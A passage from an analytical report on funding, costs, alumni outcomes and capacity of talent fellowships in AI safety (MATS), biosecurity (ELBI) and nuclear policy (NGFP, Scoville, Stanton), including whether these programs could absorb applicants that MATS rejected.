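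The MacArthur Foundation's exit was the largest recent loss of nuclear policy funding. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation gave $100 million between 2015 and 2020, about $17 million a year, and then a closing round of $30 million over three years. An evaluation it commissioned in 2020 found that its grantees had significantly helped to reduce nuclear risk, but found no clear path to the foundation's goals, which included an international agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. MacArthur ended the program earlier than first planned.

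MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews with 68 grantees, experts and funders to describe what happened after MacArthur, the largest foundation still funding the field, ended its support. Of the ten core organizations it supported to the end, nearly half found some replacement money, and most worried about keeping up their work. A few of the grantees it had paid to bring in new people reported that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. These are impressions without a count, but they suggest that the field may lack the money to keep people whom fellowships bring into nuclear policy.

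MacArthur closed several large programs within a few years. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy that the nuclear field faced the most acute problems because it had so few other funders (*After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*).

Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that MacArthur's departure would leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even counting newcomers such as Longview. In April 2025 a group led by Carnegie, with Longview, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge, announced a fund of $10.2 million over two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). The fund is likely to fill only part of the gap, although it also comes to about $5 million a year, because Carnegie was already a major funder of the field and Toma had already allowed for Longview. Persbo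 and Seyle welcome the fund as a chance to reverse the decline, but both work for PAX sapiens, which helps to pay for it.

The fund has also paid for research projects and policy dialogues so far, not fellowships. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), the first round drew nearly 500 applications, and 12 received a total of $5.44 million. The acceptance rate, about 2.4 percent, is lower than any MATS has published for its fellows. A Swedish charity, the Global Challenges Foundation, joined the consortium at the same time. Some of the money will pay junior staff at the winning organizations, but none of the 12 awards went to a program that recruits newcomers.

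### Dependence on one funder

| Program | Who pays | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| ELBI | Coefficient Giving; no other funder named | The last published three-year grant to the Center dates from 2023 |
| MATS | Coefficient Giving is a major funder; share not published | MATS is seeking other donors for its growth |
| NGFP | NNSA | Congress sets NNSA's budget each year |
| Stanton | Stanton Foundation | No end date published |
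| Scoville | Five foundations and individual donors | Carnegie's final grant ends around December 2027 |
| PONI | Not named on its own site | Unknown |

ELBI has relied on one funder, but when it lost its original funder in 2016, its classes stayed about the same size because another stepped in at once. Scoville has at least five institutional backers but much smaller classes. The number of funders seems to matter less than whether another is ready to replace one that leaves, and fewer foundations could do that in nuclear policy.

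The funding overlap between ELBI and MATS matters more for rejected AI safety applicants who treat biosecurity as a fallback, because both programs could lose places in the same year if Coefficient Giving cut its spending overall. If it only moved money from one field to the other, one program could grow as the other shrank. The nuclear fellowships are less exposed to Coefficient Giving's decisions, though Scoville and MATS could still end up asking the same donors for money.

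### Cost per fellow

The programs publish different kinds of cost figures. The 2016 grant shows one funder's total support for ELBI, Scoville publishes a salary, and MATS publishes a stipend and the estimated cost of adding one fellow.

For ELBI, the calculation uses Open Philanthropy's planned class size:

$2,744,000 ÷ (3 classes × 28 fellows) = about $32,700 per fellow

This is an upper limit on what the grant spent on each fellow, since some of the grant went to alumni activities. With classes of 31, the figure would fall to about $29,500. Both figures are in 2016 dollars, so the same program would cost more now. They also leave out the largest cost of a part-time program, the fellows' working time, which their employers pay for while they attend workshops.

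For Scoville, the salary alone comes to:

$4,283 × 6 months = $25,698

$4,283 × 9 months = $38,547

The Scoville Fellowship also gives each fellow $1,200 for conferences or courses, contributes to health insurance, and pays for travel to Washington. The host organization provides the office and supervision at its own expense. The salary and these benefits don't include the cost of the program's own staff, who select the fellows and arrange their placements.

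MATS pays more for a shorter time, and what it offers has gone up in each of its last three announced classes. MATS Research offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute (paid use of the computers on which fellows run AI models) for the twelve weeks of summer 2026, or $27,000 in total. For the ten weeks of autumn 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month of compute, which comes to $30,000. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and compute of up to $8,000 a month for non-technical fellows or $16,000 for technical ones. Twelve weeks is about 2.77 months, so the most a fellow could receive is:

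Non-technical: ($6,400 + $8,000) × 2.77 = about $40,000

Technical: ($6,400 + $16,000) × 2.77 = about $62,000

Most of the increase is compute, which a fellow might not use in full. The stipend alone totals about $17,700 over the twelve weeks, 18 percent more than in summer 2026.

These sums exclude what MATS spends on housing, meals, travel, research managers and the office. Kidd's estimate of $40,800 for each additional fellow covers more. He doesn't break it down, but if it is based on summer 2026 terms, subtracting the $27,000 leaves about $13,800 for everything else. Adding the same $13,800 to the winter 2027 offer would bring the cost up to about $54,000 for a non-technical fellow and about $76,000 for a technical fellow. A donor who budgets $40,800 for a place in 2027 could therefore fall well short.

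Kidd's figure is the marginal cost of adding one fellow to an existing program, so it probably leaves out most fixed costs, such as senior staff. The ELBI figure is an average that includes fixed costs. An extra ELBI fellow would need travel, meals and lodging for three events, and would surely cost much less than $32,700. Comparing the two figures therefore makes MATS look cheaper relative to ELBI than it is.

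Most of these numbers exclude mentors' time, which a donor can't simply buy more of. A MATS fellow takes up at least twelve hours of a mentor's time over the core program, and the mentor usually has a full-time research job elsewhere. Scoville fellows take up the time of supervisors at small nonprofits.

| Program | What the figure covers | Cost per fellow | Main things left out |
|---|---|---|---|
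| ELBI, 2016–19 | The whole grant, including alumni activities | At most about $33,000 | Pay from fellows' employers |
| Scoville, 6 to 9 months | Salary | $26,000 to $39,000 | Insurance, travel, program staff, host's office and supervision |
| MATS, summer 2026, 12 weeks | Stipend and compute | $27,000 | Housing, meals, travel, staff, mentors, extension |
| MATS, winter 2027, 12 weeks | Stipend and maximum compute | $40,000 or $62,000 | Same as above |
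| MATS, one additional fellow | Kidd's estimate | $40,800 | Probably fixed costs and the extension |

It isn't public how many MATS fellows the March 2025 grant for the extension paid for. If it was 75, the number who continued in one earlier class, the grant came to about $31,000 each. Adding Kidd's $40,800 brings the total to roughly $72,000 for a fellow who stays for the extension, or more if other donors also contributed.

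One additional fellow in the core MATS program costs $40,800, enough to pay a Scoville Fellow's salary for nine and a half months. The two aren't equivalent, because the MATS figure also covers housing, meals and computing, while Scoville Fellows pay rent in Washington from their salaries. Still, the comparison shows how much a modest grant could fund in the nuclear field. At $40,800 each, the 120 MATS fellows of summer 2026 would cost about $4.9 million for twelve weeks, nearly as much as the annual funding gap that Toma expected MacArthur to leave across all of nuclear policy.

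## How to judge what fellows went on to do

A $40,800 fellowship place is good value if it brings someone into a field for thirty years, but not if she was already in it. Most of the programs publish something about their alumni's careers, from a percentage to a list of names, but similarly worded claims can rest on very different evidence. Five questions make the claims comparable.

1. Who is in the count? A figure may cover every alumnus, only those who answered a survey, or only those whose profiles a researcher found online.
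2. How long after the program did someone check? Many fellows spend the first months looking for work or finishing a degree.
3. What counts as being in the field? One program may include interns and independent researchers living on grants, while another includes only employees.
4. Who reports the figure? A program that is recruiting or raising money has a reason to pick the most flattering of several honest numbers.
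5. What was the fellow doing before? Someone who works at a weapons laboratory both before and after a fellowship has stayed in the field, but the fellowship didn't put her there.

### The 80 percent claim from MATS

Kidd, who co-founded and runs MATS, wrote in his fundraising post that 80 percent of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10 percent founded AI safety organizations or teams. MATS Research gave nearly the same percentages when it advertised the summer 2026 program. But after counting 446 fellows in all, it gave the percentages for "alumni" without the 2025 cutoff, and it referred to "startups" instead of organizations or teams.

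The cutoff matters because people who finished in 2025 had little time to find work. Many of them would also have been in the MATS-funded extension, so a count of all alumni could include people whose AI safety job was MATS itself. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an online essay, describes the same problem at other programs, where placement rates can differ between the accomplishments page and the recruitment page. The essay attributes the differences to updated evidence rather than bad faith.

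The published survey closest to the claim is from 2024 and covers alumni of the first four MATS programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 alumni who replied (46 percent of those asked), 78 percent said they worked on AI alignment. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each alumnus worked, because the survey was incomplete. The 80 percent figure may come from that search.

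A response rate of 46 percent leaves the share of alumni who worked on alignment very uncertain. It implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 didn't reply. About 56 of those who replied worked on alignment. The true share was 36 percent if none of the other 85 did, and 90 percent if all of them did. If they did so half as often as those who replied, it was about 57 percent.

The result also depends on what counts as working in the field. Of the people who replied, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment, and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. The 49 percent is the better figure for a funder who wants to know how many alumni have a job in the field, though it includes interns. Some answers don't fit any category well. One alumnus was a postdoctoral researcher on other subjects who thought about alignment in their spare time, and another had gone back to a doctorate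 and was trying to base it on an idea from MATS.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, about 28 percent of the 446 if it asked everyone. MATS describes the sample as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound. The published results also contradict each other. According to the text, 50 to 80 percent or more of respondents work at an AI safety organization. In the table by class, the share is 83 to 100 percent, or about 101 of 106 people, and about 86 of the same 106 also work at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI. The text also reports that alumni credit MATS with contacts and a stronger résumé more often than with skills, but the counts are 32 mentions for skills, 30 for the résumé and 24 for contacts. Until MATS reconciles these figures, the survey is good evidence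 only that most respondents are still in the field.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, is the most useful outside check. Clay reviewed 647 profiles of people from nine AI safety fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and estimated that around 80 percent worked in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide who was in the field, and he describes the result as directional.

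Clay could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. If he is right, the profiles show that 27 to 40 percent of all alumni work in AI safety, but not what the alumni he couldn't include are doing. One reader pointed out to him that people who have left the field have less reason to advertise an AI safety fellowship, so the missing alumni are probably less likely to work in it. MATS's surveys probably miss the same people, so the agreement between the two 80 percent figures is less reassuring than it looks.

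Clay's profiles also include people who were still fellows at the time. Of all 647 people, 11 percent did a second fellowship after the one he was studying. The share was 7 percent for MATS, 15 percent for Pivotal and 20 percent for ERA. A second fellowship may be a sensible step, but a funder shouldn't count it as a permanent job.

None of these figures describes fellows at a fixed time after their fellowship, and a single undated percentage mixes recent fellows with people who finished years ago. MATS did follow up at a fixed time for its review of the spring 2024 extension, when it surveyed and interviewed 18 fellows about five months after the program. A funder could ask every program to do the same at six months, one year and two years.

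The claim about founders counts people rather than organizations, so two alumni who start a company together count twice. Ten percent of 446 is about 45 people, while MATS Research names six organizations and says there are more. But founders provide some of the best individual evidence that the program made a difference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says the company almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. He is better placed to know than anyone else, though MATS chose his statement for a recruitment post.

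### The NNSA and Scoville fellowships

PNNL reports that about 70 percent of the 2024–25 class of NNSA Graduate Fellows took jobs with ties to national security. The Department of Energy, its national laboratories and its contractors hired 55.5 percent of the class, and other national security employers hired 14 percent. The percentages fit a class of 65 slightly better than a class of 59, so PNNL seems to have counted everyone who started, including the six who didn't finish, which is stricter than counting only those who finished.

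The measure is loose mainly because PNNL counts any job at a national laboratory as part of the nuclear security enterprise, although the laboratories also do a great deal of other research. By this definition, a former fellow who is chief operating officer of a quantum science center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory would count as working in nuclear security. For a funder interested only in nuclear policy, 55.5 percent is therefore an upper limit for this class, unless some of the other employers gave fellows nuclear work.

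PNNL also reports that about 85 percent of its 800-plus alumni left the fellowship for a job tied to national security. That figure isn't comparable with MATS's, because it describes alumni's first jobs and MATS's describes their current work. An alumnus who spent two years at NNSA and then joined a bank would count as a success only in the PNNL figure. The share for PNNL's 2024–25 class is about 15 points below the long-run average, which may be partly because PNNL had no employment data for some fellows when it published. Excluding them would raise the class's share to at least 79 percent.

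PNNL's feature for the program's thirtieth anniversary describes three siblings who were all fellows and lists the current positions of eight other alumni, including a senior NNSA official. These 11 are just over 1 percent of the 850 alumni. Their careers are examples of what fellows can go on to do, but PNNL picked them, so they don't show what fellows usually do.

The Scoville Peace Fellowship publishes totals but no placement rate. Its *Impact* reports 222 fellowships awarded since 1987. Of those fellows, 129 have earned a doctorate, law degree or master's degree, and nine more were studying for a doctorate, master's or medical degree. Together they make up 62 percent of fellows, but a law degree can lead to many kinds of work, and many recent graduates who compete for a fellowship in Washington would have gone to graduate school anyway.

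The Scoville Peace Fellowship says that host organizations hire "many" of their fellows at the end of the fellowship and that others go to nonprofits, government, universities or the media. It links to a list of former fellows' jobs and studies, but the list includes only those related to international peace and security, so nobody can calculate from it alone what share of fellows stayed in the field. Looking up all 222 people would take about 55 hours at 15 minutes each.

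### Where the 2026 network fellows started

The question about earlier work matters most for network fellowships, because their fellows keep their present jobs. CSIS publishes biographies of the 26 Nuclear Scholars of 2026. Eighteen already had a job connected with nuclear weapons, nuclear security or deterrence. Another six were graduate students working on those or closely related subjects, at universities including MIT, Harvard and Georgetown. The other two had done nuclear work earlier. One had helped with nuclear weapons oversight in a congressional office before joining a research institute, and the other had studied NATO deterrence at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

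Fifteen of the 18 worked in or for the government's nuclear programs. Four were at NNSA, and two worked for contractors that support it. Seven served in or supported the armed forces or the Pentagon, including a planner at US Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Two were at national laboratories. The other three did research at universities or think tanks.

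If none of the 26 Nuclear Scholars changed jobs and none of the students among them found one, CSIS could still truthfully report that 69 percent of the class works in the nuclear field. That matches the share of NNSA Graduate Fellows who went into national security in 2025, even though the Nuclear Scholars Initiative would have changed nobody's job. The program could add at most eight people to the field, and six of them are already studying for a career in it.

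Some scholars also had the contacts that a network fellowship provides. Before this class began, one had worked at CSIS, one had interned there, one had spoken on a PONI panel, and one had joined another CSIS program for nuclear scholars. The initiative may still help them a great deal, for instance by introducing a missile officer to an arms control negotiator. A better measure would be what they do together afterwards, such as joint papers, moves between the military and policy offices, or invitations to advise.

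The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives only names and employers for the 25 ELBI fellows of 2026, so the count for them is rougher. Ten work for organizations concerned mainly with disease, health emergencies or the security of biotechnology, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the World Health Organization, the European Commission's health emergency department and the Center itself. Four are at research groups that cover biological risks along with others, such as RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks. The other 11 work for employers too broad to show whether a fellow works on biological risks, including MIT, the US State Department and another part of the European Commission.

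At least 14 of the 25 (56 percent) worked somewhere with a clear connection to biosecurity when the Center chose them. The true number is probably higher, because an official in the UK Cabinet Office who applies to a biosecurity fellowship, for example, may well work on biosecurity already. The eligibility rules also suggest this, since applicants need a graduate degree, a place in a doctoral program, or three years' experience in a related profession.

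ELBI's lists of earlier classes don't show what alumni did next either, because they give each person's employer at the time of the fellowship. Four fellows from the classes of 2019 to 2022 are still listed under Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. But the lists do give a starting point for every fellow since 2017, so anyone who looked up the same people today could count how many had entered biosecurity, left it or moved to a more senior post.

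| Program | Published evidence | Who is counted | When | What the fellow did before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Kidd's claim | 80% work on AI safety | Alumni from before 2025 | At least some months after the program | Not given |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% in alignment work, 49% working or interning | 72 people, 46% of those asked | Roughly six months to two years after | Highest degree only |
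| Nine AI safety fellowships, Clay | About 80% in AI safety | 647 LinkedIn profiles, a third to a half of alumni | Varies; includes current fellows | Earlier fellowships only |
| NGFP, 2024–25 class | About 70% in national security | Apparently all 65 who started | End of the fellowship | Degree level and subject |
| NGFP, all classes | About 85% in national security | More than 800 alumni | First job afterwards | Not given |
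| Scoville | 129 of 222 have graduate degrees | All fellows since 1987 | Any time since | University |
| Nuclear Scholars, 2026 | 18 of 26 already in nuclear jobs | Whole class | About when chosen | Full biographies |
| ELBI, 2026 | At least 14 of 25 at employers linked to biosecurity | Whole class | About when chosen | Employer only |

### What would have happened anyway

Even a complete and careful count of alumni would not tell a funder how many of them a fellowship brought into the field. For that, she needs the counterfactual, meaning what the same people would have done without the fellowship:

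effect = share of fellows in the field later − share who would have been there anyway

If MATS's 80 percent placement rate is accurate, and 60 percent of the same people would have entered AI safety without the program, it added 20 percentage points, or one person for every five places. At $40,800 a place, each additional person cost $204,000. If only 30 percent would have entered anyway, the same placement rate means the program added one person for every two places, at $81,600 each.

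Placement rates can miss a fellowship's effect on how soon people enter the field. Kidd writes that MATS emphasizes acceleration over conversion, because training a researcher takes a long time and depends on a small number of mentors. If fellows take their first AI safety job three months after applying, and similar people without the fellowship take theirs after 12 months, everyone has a job in the field two years after applying, but the fellows have worked in it for 21 months and the others for 12. An evaluation of a program with MATS's aims should therefore count months worked in the field as well as the share of people in it.

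Some programs ask their fellows what difference the fellowship made. In its 2024 survey, MATS reported that for 78 percent of respondents, their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the program. Only 68 percent had published anything on alignment, so the 78 percent must refer to that group, or about 53 percent of all respondents. Counting "possibly" together with "probably" also makes the figure weaker evidence of the program's effect. People who credit MATS with their careers are also more likely to answer its surveys.

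Still, some alumni described concretely what they might have done otherwise. One thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine-learning job. Another said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure whether the change was for the better.

Comparing fellows with refused applicants gives better evidence, because the refused applicants wanted the same place and didn't get it. Comparing all of both groups would be unfair, since the program chose the fellows for their promise. The lowest-ranked people accepted and the highest-ranked people refused are much more alike. If the program ranked its applicants and the cutoff fell where it did mainly because places ran out, a clear difference between these two groups a few years later is probably due to the fellowship. Economists call a study that uses such a cutoff a regression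 discontinuity design.

This comparison is also the relevant one for a funder deciding whether to pay for more places, because those places would go to people just below the present cutoff. The effect on them matters more to that decision than the effect on the strongest fellow in the class.

MATS has suitable people for such a study. In summer 2026 it put 63 ranked applicants on a waitlist, and it could compare them with the 63 lowest-ranked of the 126 people who received offers, matched within each stream because streams rank separately. The number of people limits what the study could detect. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a difference between two groups is:

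margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and p is the overall share of people in the field. With p = 0.6 and 63 people in each group, the margin is about 17 percentage points. A real effect of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Pooling three classes of that size would reduce the margin to about 10 points.

The NGFP could make a similar comparison between the 65 fellows in its 2024–25 class and the 133 people it interviewed but didn't select. The margin of error would be about 15 points, although the groups would be less closely matched because the fellows include the strongest candidates. Comparing one ELBI class of 25 fellows with the next 25 applicants would give a margin of 27 points. ELBI would also need to compare a different outcome. If most of the rejected applicants already work in biosecurity, like most of the fellows, nearly everyone in both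 groups will be in the field later, so the Center should compare promotions, moves into government or new collaborations.

Some refused applicants will become fellows anyway. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before, so some of the people on its waitlist will probably become fellows later. Others will join a different fellowship or get a late offer when someone declines. The study should group people by the first decision they received, even if they later become fellows. It would then measure the value of getting this place now compared with the next best option, which is what an applicant needs to know. But it would understate the value of fellowships as a whole, because many people in the comparison group would have had one.

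The evaluator should also use the same method to find everyone's current job, preferably checking public profiles without knowing who received an offer. A survey would get more replies from fellows than from rejected applicants.

When MATS accepted about 15 percent of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options. He thinks a junior researcher's realistic alternative is to apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers emails. If he is right, the people just below the cutoff should be well behind the fellows two years later. But very proficient people are also the most likely to get a job without help, and if they do, the gap would be small. Only data on the rejected applicants can show how large the gap is.

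Choosing some fellows by lottery would show a program's effect more clearly than comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff, because only chance would separate the groups. Kidd has set out the case for randomizing among MATS applicants. He notes that the risk falls on the wider world, not on the participants, presumably because a weaker class would do less useful safety research. A lottery limited to applicants near the cutoff would sacrifice much less of that research. MATS could make its first 96 offers as usual and draw the last 30 at random from the 60 applicants ranked next. It can barely tell those applicants apart, so the class would be only slightly weaker, but MATS would need several classes to get a usable sample.

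Clay asked other researchers to find out what proportion of fellows would have entered AI safety anyway. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, nobody appears to have done so. Kidd agrees that an independent evaluation would be better than one by a program or its funder, but he thinks it would need people with serious expertise in AI safety strategy, who are hard to hire. He also points out that the final goal of reducing the risk of catastrophe can't be observed directly in the near term.

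Those are good reasons to doubt that anyone can soon measure the full value of a fellowship. They apply much less to the narrower question of whether people just below the cutoff ended up in the field. Answering that question for one summer of MATS would take a list of 126 names, the matching public profiles, and the applicants' permission to use the data.

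## How many rejected AI safety applicants the existing programs could take

The applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS are also the ones another field would most want. People who suggest that biosecurity and nuclear policy could absorb them, meaning give them a place and then a job, are relying on four premises:

1. Many rejected AI safety applicants are good enough to do well in biosecurity or nuclear policy.
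2. They are eligible for the programs in those fields.
3. Those programs have places open.
4. Jobs follow.

All four premises have to be true of the same people. If 60 applicants are good enough and 60 are eligible, but few are both, biosecurity and nuclear policy can absorb very few of them. Whether fellows find jobs afterward depends more on employers and their budgets than on the fellowships, but current figures are enough to test the other three premises.

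### How many came close

MATS made offers to 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. The other 2,077 include far fewer suitable applicants than that total suggests. Mentor streams had ranked only 63 of them (3 percent), and MATS put those 63 on its waitlist. They are the clearest near-misses, because a stream had looked closely at each of them and would presumably have taken them if it had room. Of the remaining 2,014, 1,399 never got as far as applying to a stream, and 615 applied to streams that didn't rank them.

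The count of 63 probably leaves out some capable people, because a stream with two places has little reason to rank twenty applicants. Counting every rejected applicant whom a stream invited to a work test or an interview as a near-miss would raise the total to 393, or 19 percent of those rejected. But streams examined 330 of these people and then did not rank them, so the evidence about them is mixed.

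Nuclear policy fellowships and much of biosecurity need people who want to work on policy, but few of the applicants who narrowly missed an offer had shown an interest in it. The table shows how many people without an offer applied to each track.

| Track chosen | No offer | Reached stage 3, no offer | Ranked, no offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,576 | 531 | 40 |
| Theory | 651 | 193 | 39 |
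| Policy and strategy | 428 | 184 | 13 |
| Technical governance | 353 | 137 | 5 |
| Compute infrastructure | 271 | 63 | 8 |
| All applicants, each counted once | 2,077 | 678 | 63 |

Applicants could choose more than one track, so the 13 near-misses in policy and strategy and the five in technical governance are between 13 and 18 people. Some of them had also chosen the empirical or theory track and may have been ranked by an empirical stream, so policy mentors may have wanted fewer than 13 of the people MATS couldn't fit in.

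### What a high score in AI research shows

Most of the other applicants who were nearly accepted are technical. Kidd called many of the people MATS rejected very proficient, but he meant as researchers or engineers, which is weak evidence of whether they would be good at nuclear policy.

The score MATS used to shrink its empirical track gives 50 percent of its weight to research skills, 35 percent to technical execution and 15 percent to soft skills. It counts distant experience for less, so a historian of arms control would lose up to 40 percent of her research score. Knowledge of deterrence, of how Congress works or of biology earns no points by itself.

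Suppose two applicants each score 3 out of 4 for research skills, with directly relevant experience. One scores 4 on every technical measure and 1 for soft skills, and the other has the reverse scores.

0.50 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 1 = 3.05

0.50 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 2.45

The first applicant is well above 2.46, the average among empirical applicants who reached the third stage, and the second is just below it. The second is probably the better candidate for a job briefing a senator. MATS is right to prefer the first for experiments on AI models, but a nuclear program that recruited from the top of MATS's list would be using the wrong ranking.

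The policy programs look for other things. The Nuclear Security Working Group selects congressional fellows on professional experience, communication skills, specialized knowledge and references. The Scoville Fellowship looks for good writers who can handle a fast-paced office, and prefers people who have done some activism or advocacy. Its application includes a 750-word essay on the greatest emerging threat to international peace, and ELBI asks for up to 1,000 words on a current problem in biosecurity. People on the MATS waitlist may well write good essays, since good researchers tend to learn quickly, but being on the waitlist isn't evidence that they can.

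Knowledge of AI has uses in nuclear policy, and three of the 26 Nuclear Scholars of 2026 have worked on AI. According to CSIS, one studies how AI decision-making affects civil nuclear security, one at Sandia National Laboratories studies how people and AI systems work together in high-risk settings, and one helped prepare an amendment in Congress on AI and nuclear escalation. But none of them came from AI safety. The first has a doctorate in nuclear engineering, the second works on nuclear deterrence, and the third is a physicist who went to work in Congress.

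The same is true of a newer program that covers both subjects. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) describes a program for mid-career security practitioners, with members from the US military, civilian agencies and the national laboratories. The program teaches them about AI. An AI researcher who wanted to learn about nuclear weapons would be a poor fit, and early in her career she would probably be too junior.

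Technical applicants have an easier route into biosecurity, through Pivotal's biodefense fellowship and the new biosecurity track at MATS. Both organizations already run AI safety fellowships, so these options partly reflect AI safety programs expanding into biosecurity.

### Counting the places

For most programs, the number of places is the size of the latest class. The Scoville Fellowship took five fellows over a year, three for fall 2025 and two for spring 2026. The Stanton fellowships are harder to count because each host chooses its own fellows. The most recent full list, in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar* (2024), has 15 fellows for 2024–25.

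| Program | Places in a year | Full-time places |
|---|---|---|
| ELBI | 25 | 0 |
| Nuclear Scholars Initiative | 26 | 0 |
| NNSA Graduate Fellowship (NGFP) | 72 | 72 |
| NSWG Congressional Fellowship | Up to 4 | Up to 4 |
| Scoville Fellowship | 5 | 5 |
| Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 147 | 96 |

The Stanton figure is probably too high now. RAND had three Stanton fellows in 2024–25, two the next year and one for 2026–27. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had two in 2024–25 but now awards one fellowship a year, according to its *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship*. Texas A&M still had two fellows in 2025–26, according to *Texas A&M Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Participate in 2025 Fellows Meeting* (2025), an announcement by NSSPI, the university's nuclear security center. If the other hosts haven't changed their numbers, there are now about 12 Stanton places.

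The second column of figures is more useful to a rejected applicant because it leaves out ELBI and the Nuclear Scholars Initiative, during which the applicant would still need a job to live on. Excluding those two programs reduces the total from 147 places to 96, three-quarters of which are at the NGFP.

Nearly all of the 96 full-time places are in nuclear policy. Only the few at Scoville are open to someone who wants to work on biosecurity. If Pivotal's biodefense fellowship runs every year at the size Pivotal planned for 2026, it would add at least 20 places and bring the total to about 116.

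Even 96 overstates how many people the programs help, because one person often fills several places over a few years. For example, one of the 2026 Nuclear Scholars was due to start a year-long NNSA fellowship in June. A member of PONI's new Congressional Fellowship was working in Senator Mark Kelly's office as an NSWG fellow and had previously been an NNSA Graduate Fellow.

The table omits several smaller programs because few AI safety applicants could use them. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Training the Next Generation* (2026) describes ten summer places for undergraduates, who came from Middlebury College and partner institutions. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS names 2027 Congressional Fellows* (2026) announces two congressional fellowships for the society's members.

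The next table compares the places with one round of MATS, as if every program gave all its places to people MATS had rejected.

| Group of rejected applicants | People | 147 places | 96 full-time places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by a stream | 63 | 2.3 per person | 1.5 per person |
| Tested or interviewed by a stream, including those ranked | 393 | Enough for 37% | Enough for 24% |
| Everyone without an offer | 2,077 | Enough for 7% | Enough for 5% |

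The 96 full-time places in the first row are enough for the 63 near-misses from one MATS class, but those places are for a whole year, and MATS is moving to three classes a year. If each class left 63 near-misses, there would be 189 a year for the 96 places. The real number of people would be lower, because some of them apply to MATS again and the other classes may be smaller. The programs could not take most rejected applicants, since even if they admitted nobody else, they would have room for only about one in 14 (last row).

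### Who could apply

The eligibility rules remove many of those places for a typical MATS applicant.

| Program | Degree | Experience | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBI | Graduate degree or doctoral enrollment | Three years in a related field can replace the degree | Any country not under US embargo or sanctions |
| Nuclear Scholars | Graduate students and young professionals | Less than seven years | Limited places for non-US citizens |
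| NGFP | In graduate school, or within 18 months of it | None required | US only |
| NSWG | Graduate degree in a relevant field | Strong record in national security | US only |
| Scoville | Bachelor's degree | Proven interest in peace and security | US preferred; others must live in the US |
| Stanton | Doctorate or close to one, with a few exceptions | Research on nuclear security | Depends on the host |

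Stanton fellowships require the most academic training of these programs. Of the 15 fellows in 2024–25, 12 had doctorates and the other three were finishing them. Doctoral candidates applying for the fellowship at MIT must have finished three chapters of a dissertation on nuclear security, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program*, and RAND has a similar rule. None of the 32 people on RAND's list of Stanton fellows since 2010 has a doctorate in computer science. A rejected AI safety applicant is very unlikely to get one of these fellowships unless she is already a nuclear scholar.

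Scoville accepts applicants with only a bachelor's degree. So did the NNSA's post-bachelor's fellowship, whose first class was 2025–26. For the 2026–27 class, PNNL required a degree completed between April 2024 and the end of 2025, so an engineer who graduated in 2022 couldn't apply. The general eligibility rules for 2027–28 mention only current and recent graduate students, and it isn't clear whether the post-bachelor's route is still open.

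Few programs ask for many years of work, but most want evidence of interest in the subject. Scoville says its fellowship is for people with a demonstrated interest in the field, not for those who want to "try a semester in Washington." The Nuclear Security Working Group doesn't expect extensive nuclear experience, but successful candidates have some familiarity with nuclear policy before they apply. An applicant who turned to either program only after a rejection from MATS would have little evidence of interest in its field.

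ELBI's rules are more open. Its personal statement covers the applicant's interest in exploring a career in biosecurity, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepts a graduate degree in any subject, so someone with a master's in computer science qualifies. Someone with only a bachelor's degree and three years as a software engineer may not, because the Center lists fields such as public health, medicine and national security.

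**Citizenship.** MATS accepts all nationalities, and MATS Research says roughly half of its fellows are international. The NGFP and the NSWG fellowship, which together have 76 of the 96 full-time places, take only US citizens, as does CFR for its Stanton place. The Carnegie Endowment is one of the few hosts that recruit abroad. Its *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship* offers to sponsor visas, but applicants must have a law degree or a doctorate, or be due to finish one within a year.

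The share of MATS applicants who are international isn't public, and it could be well above or below half. If half of the near-misses are international, about 32 of the 63 would meet the NGFP's citizenship requirement. Of the 18 or fewer who are interested in policy, about nine would.

NNSA Graduate Fellows must be able to get a security clearance, and the process begins as soon as a candidate accepts an offer. Investigators look at employment, education, finances, criminal record and past addresses. According to PNNL, candidates must not have used any federally illegal drug in the 12 months before the clearance request. The rule includes CBD and anything legal only under state law, so a Californian who uses cannabis legally would have to stop a year ahead. Many people are unaffected, but these requirements rule out the largest program in the field for some, who may not find out until late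 in the process.

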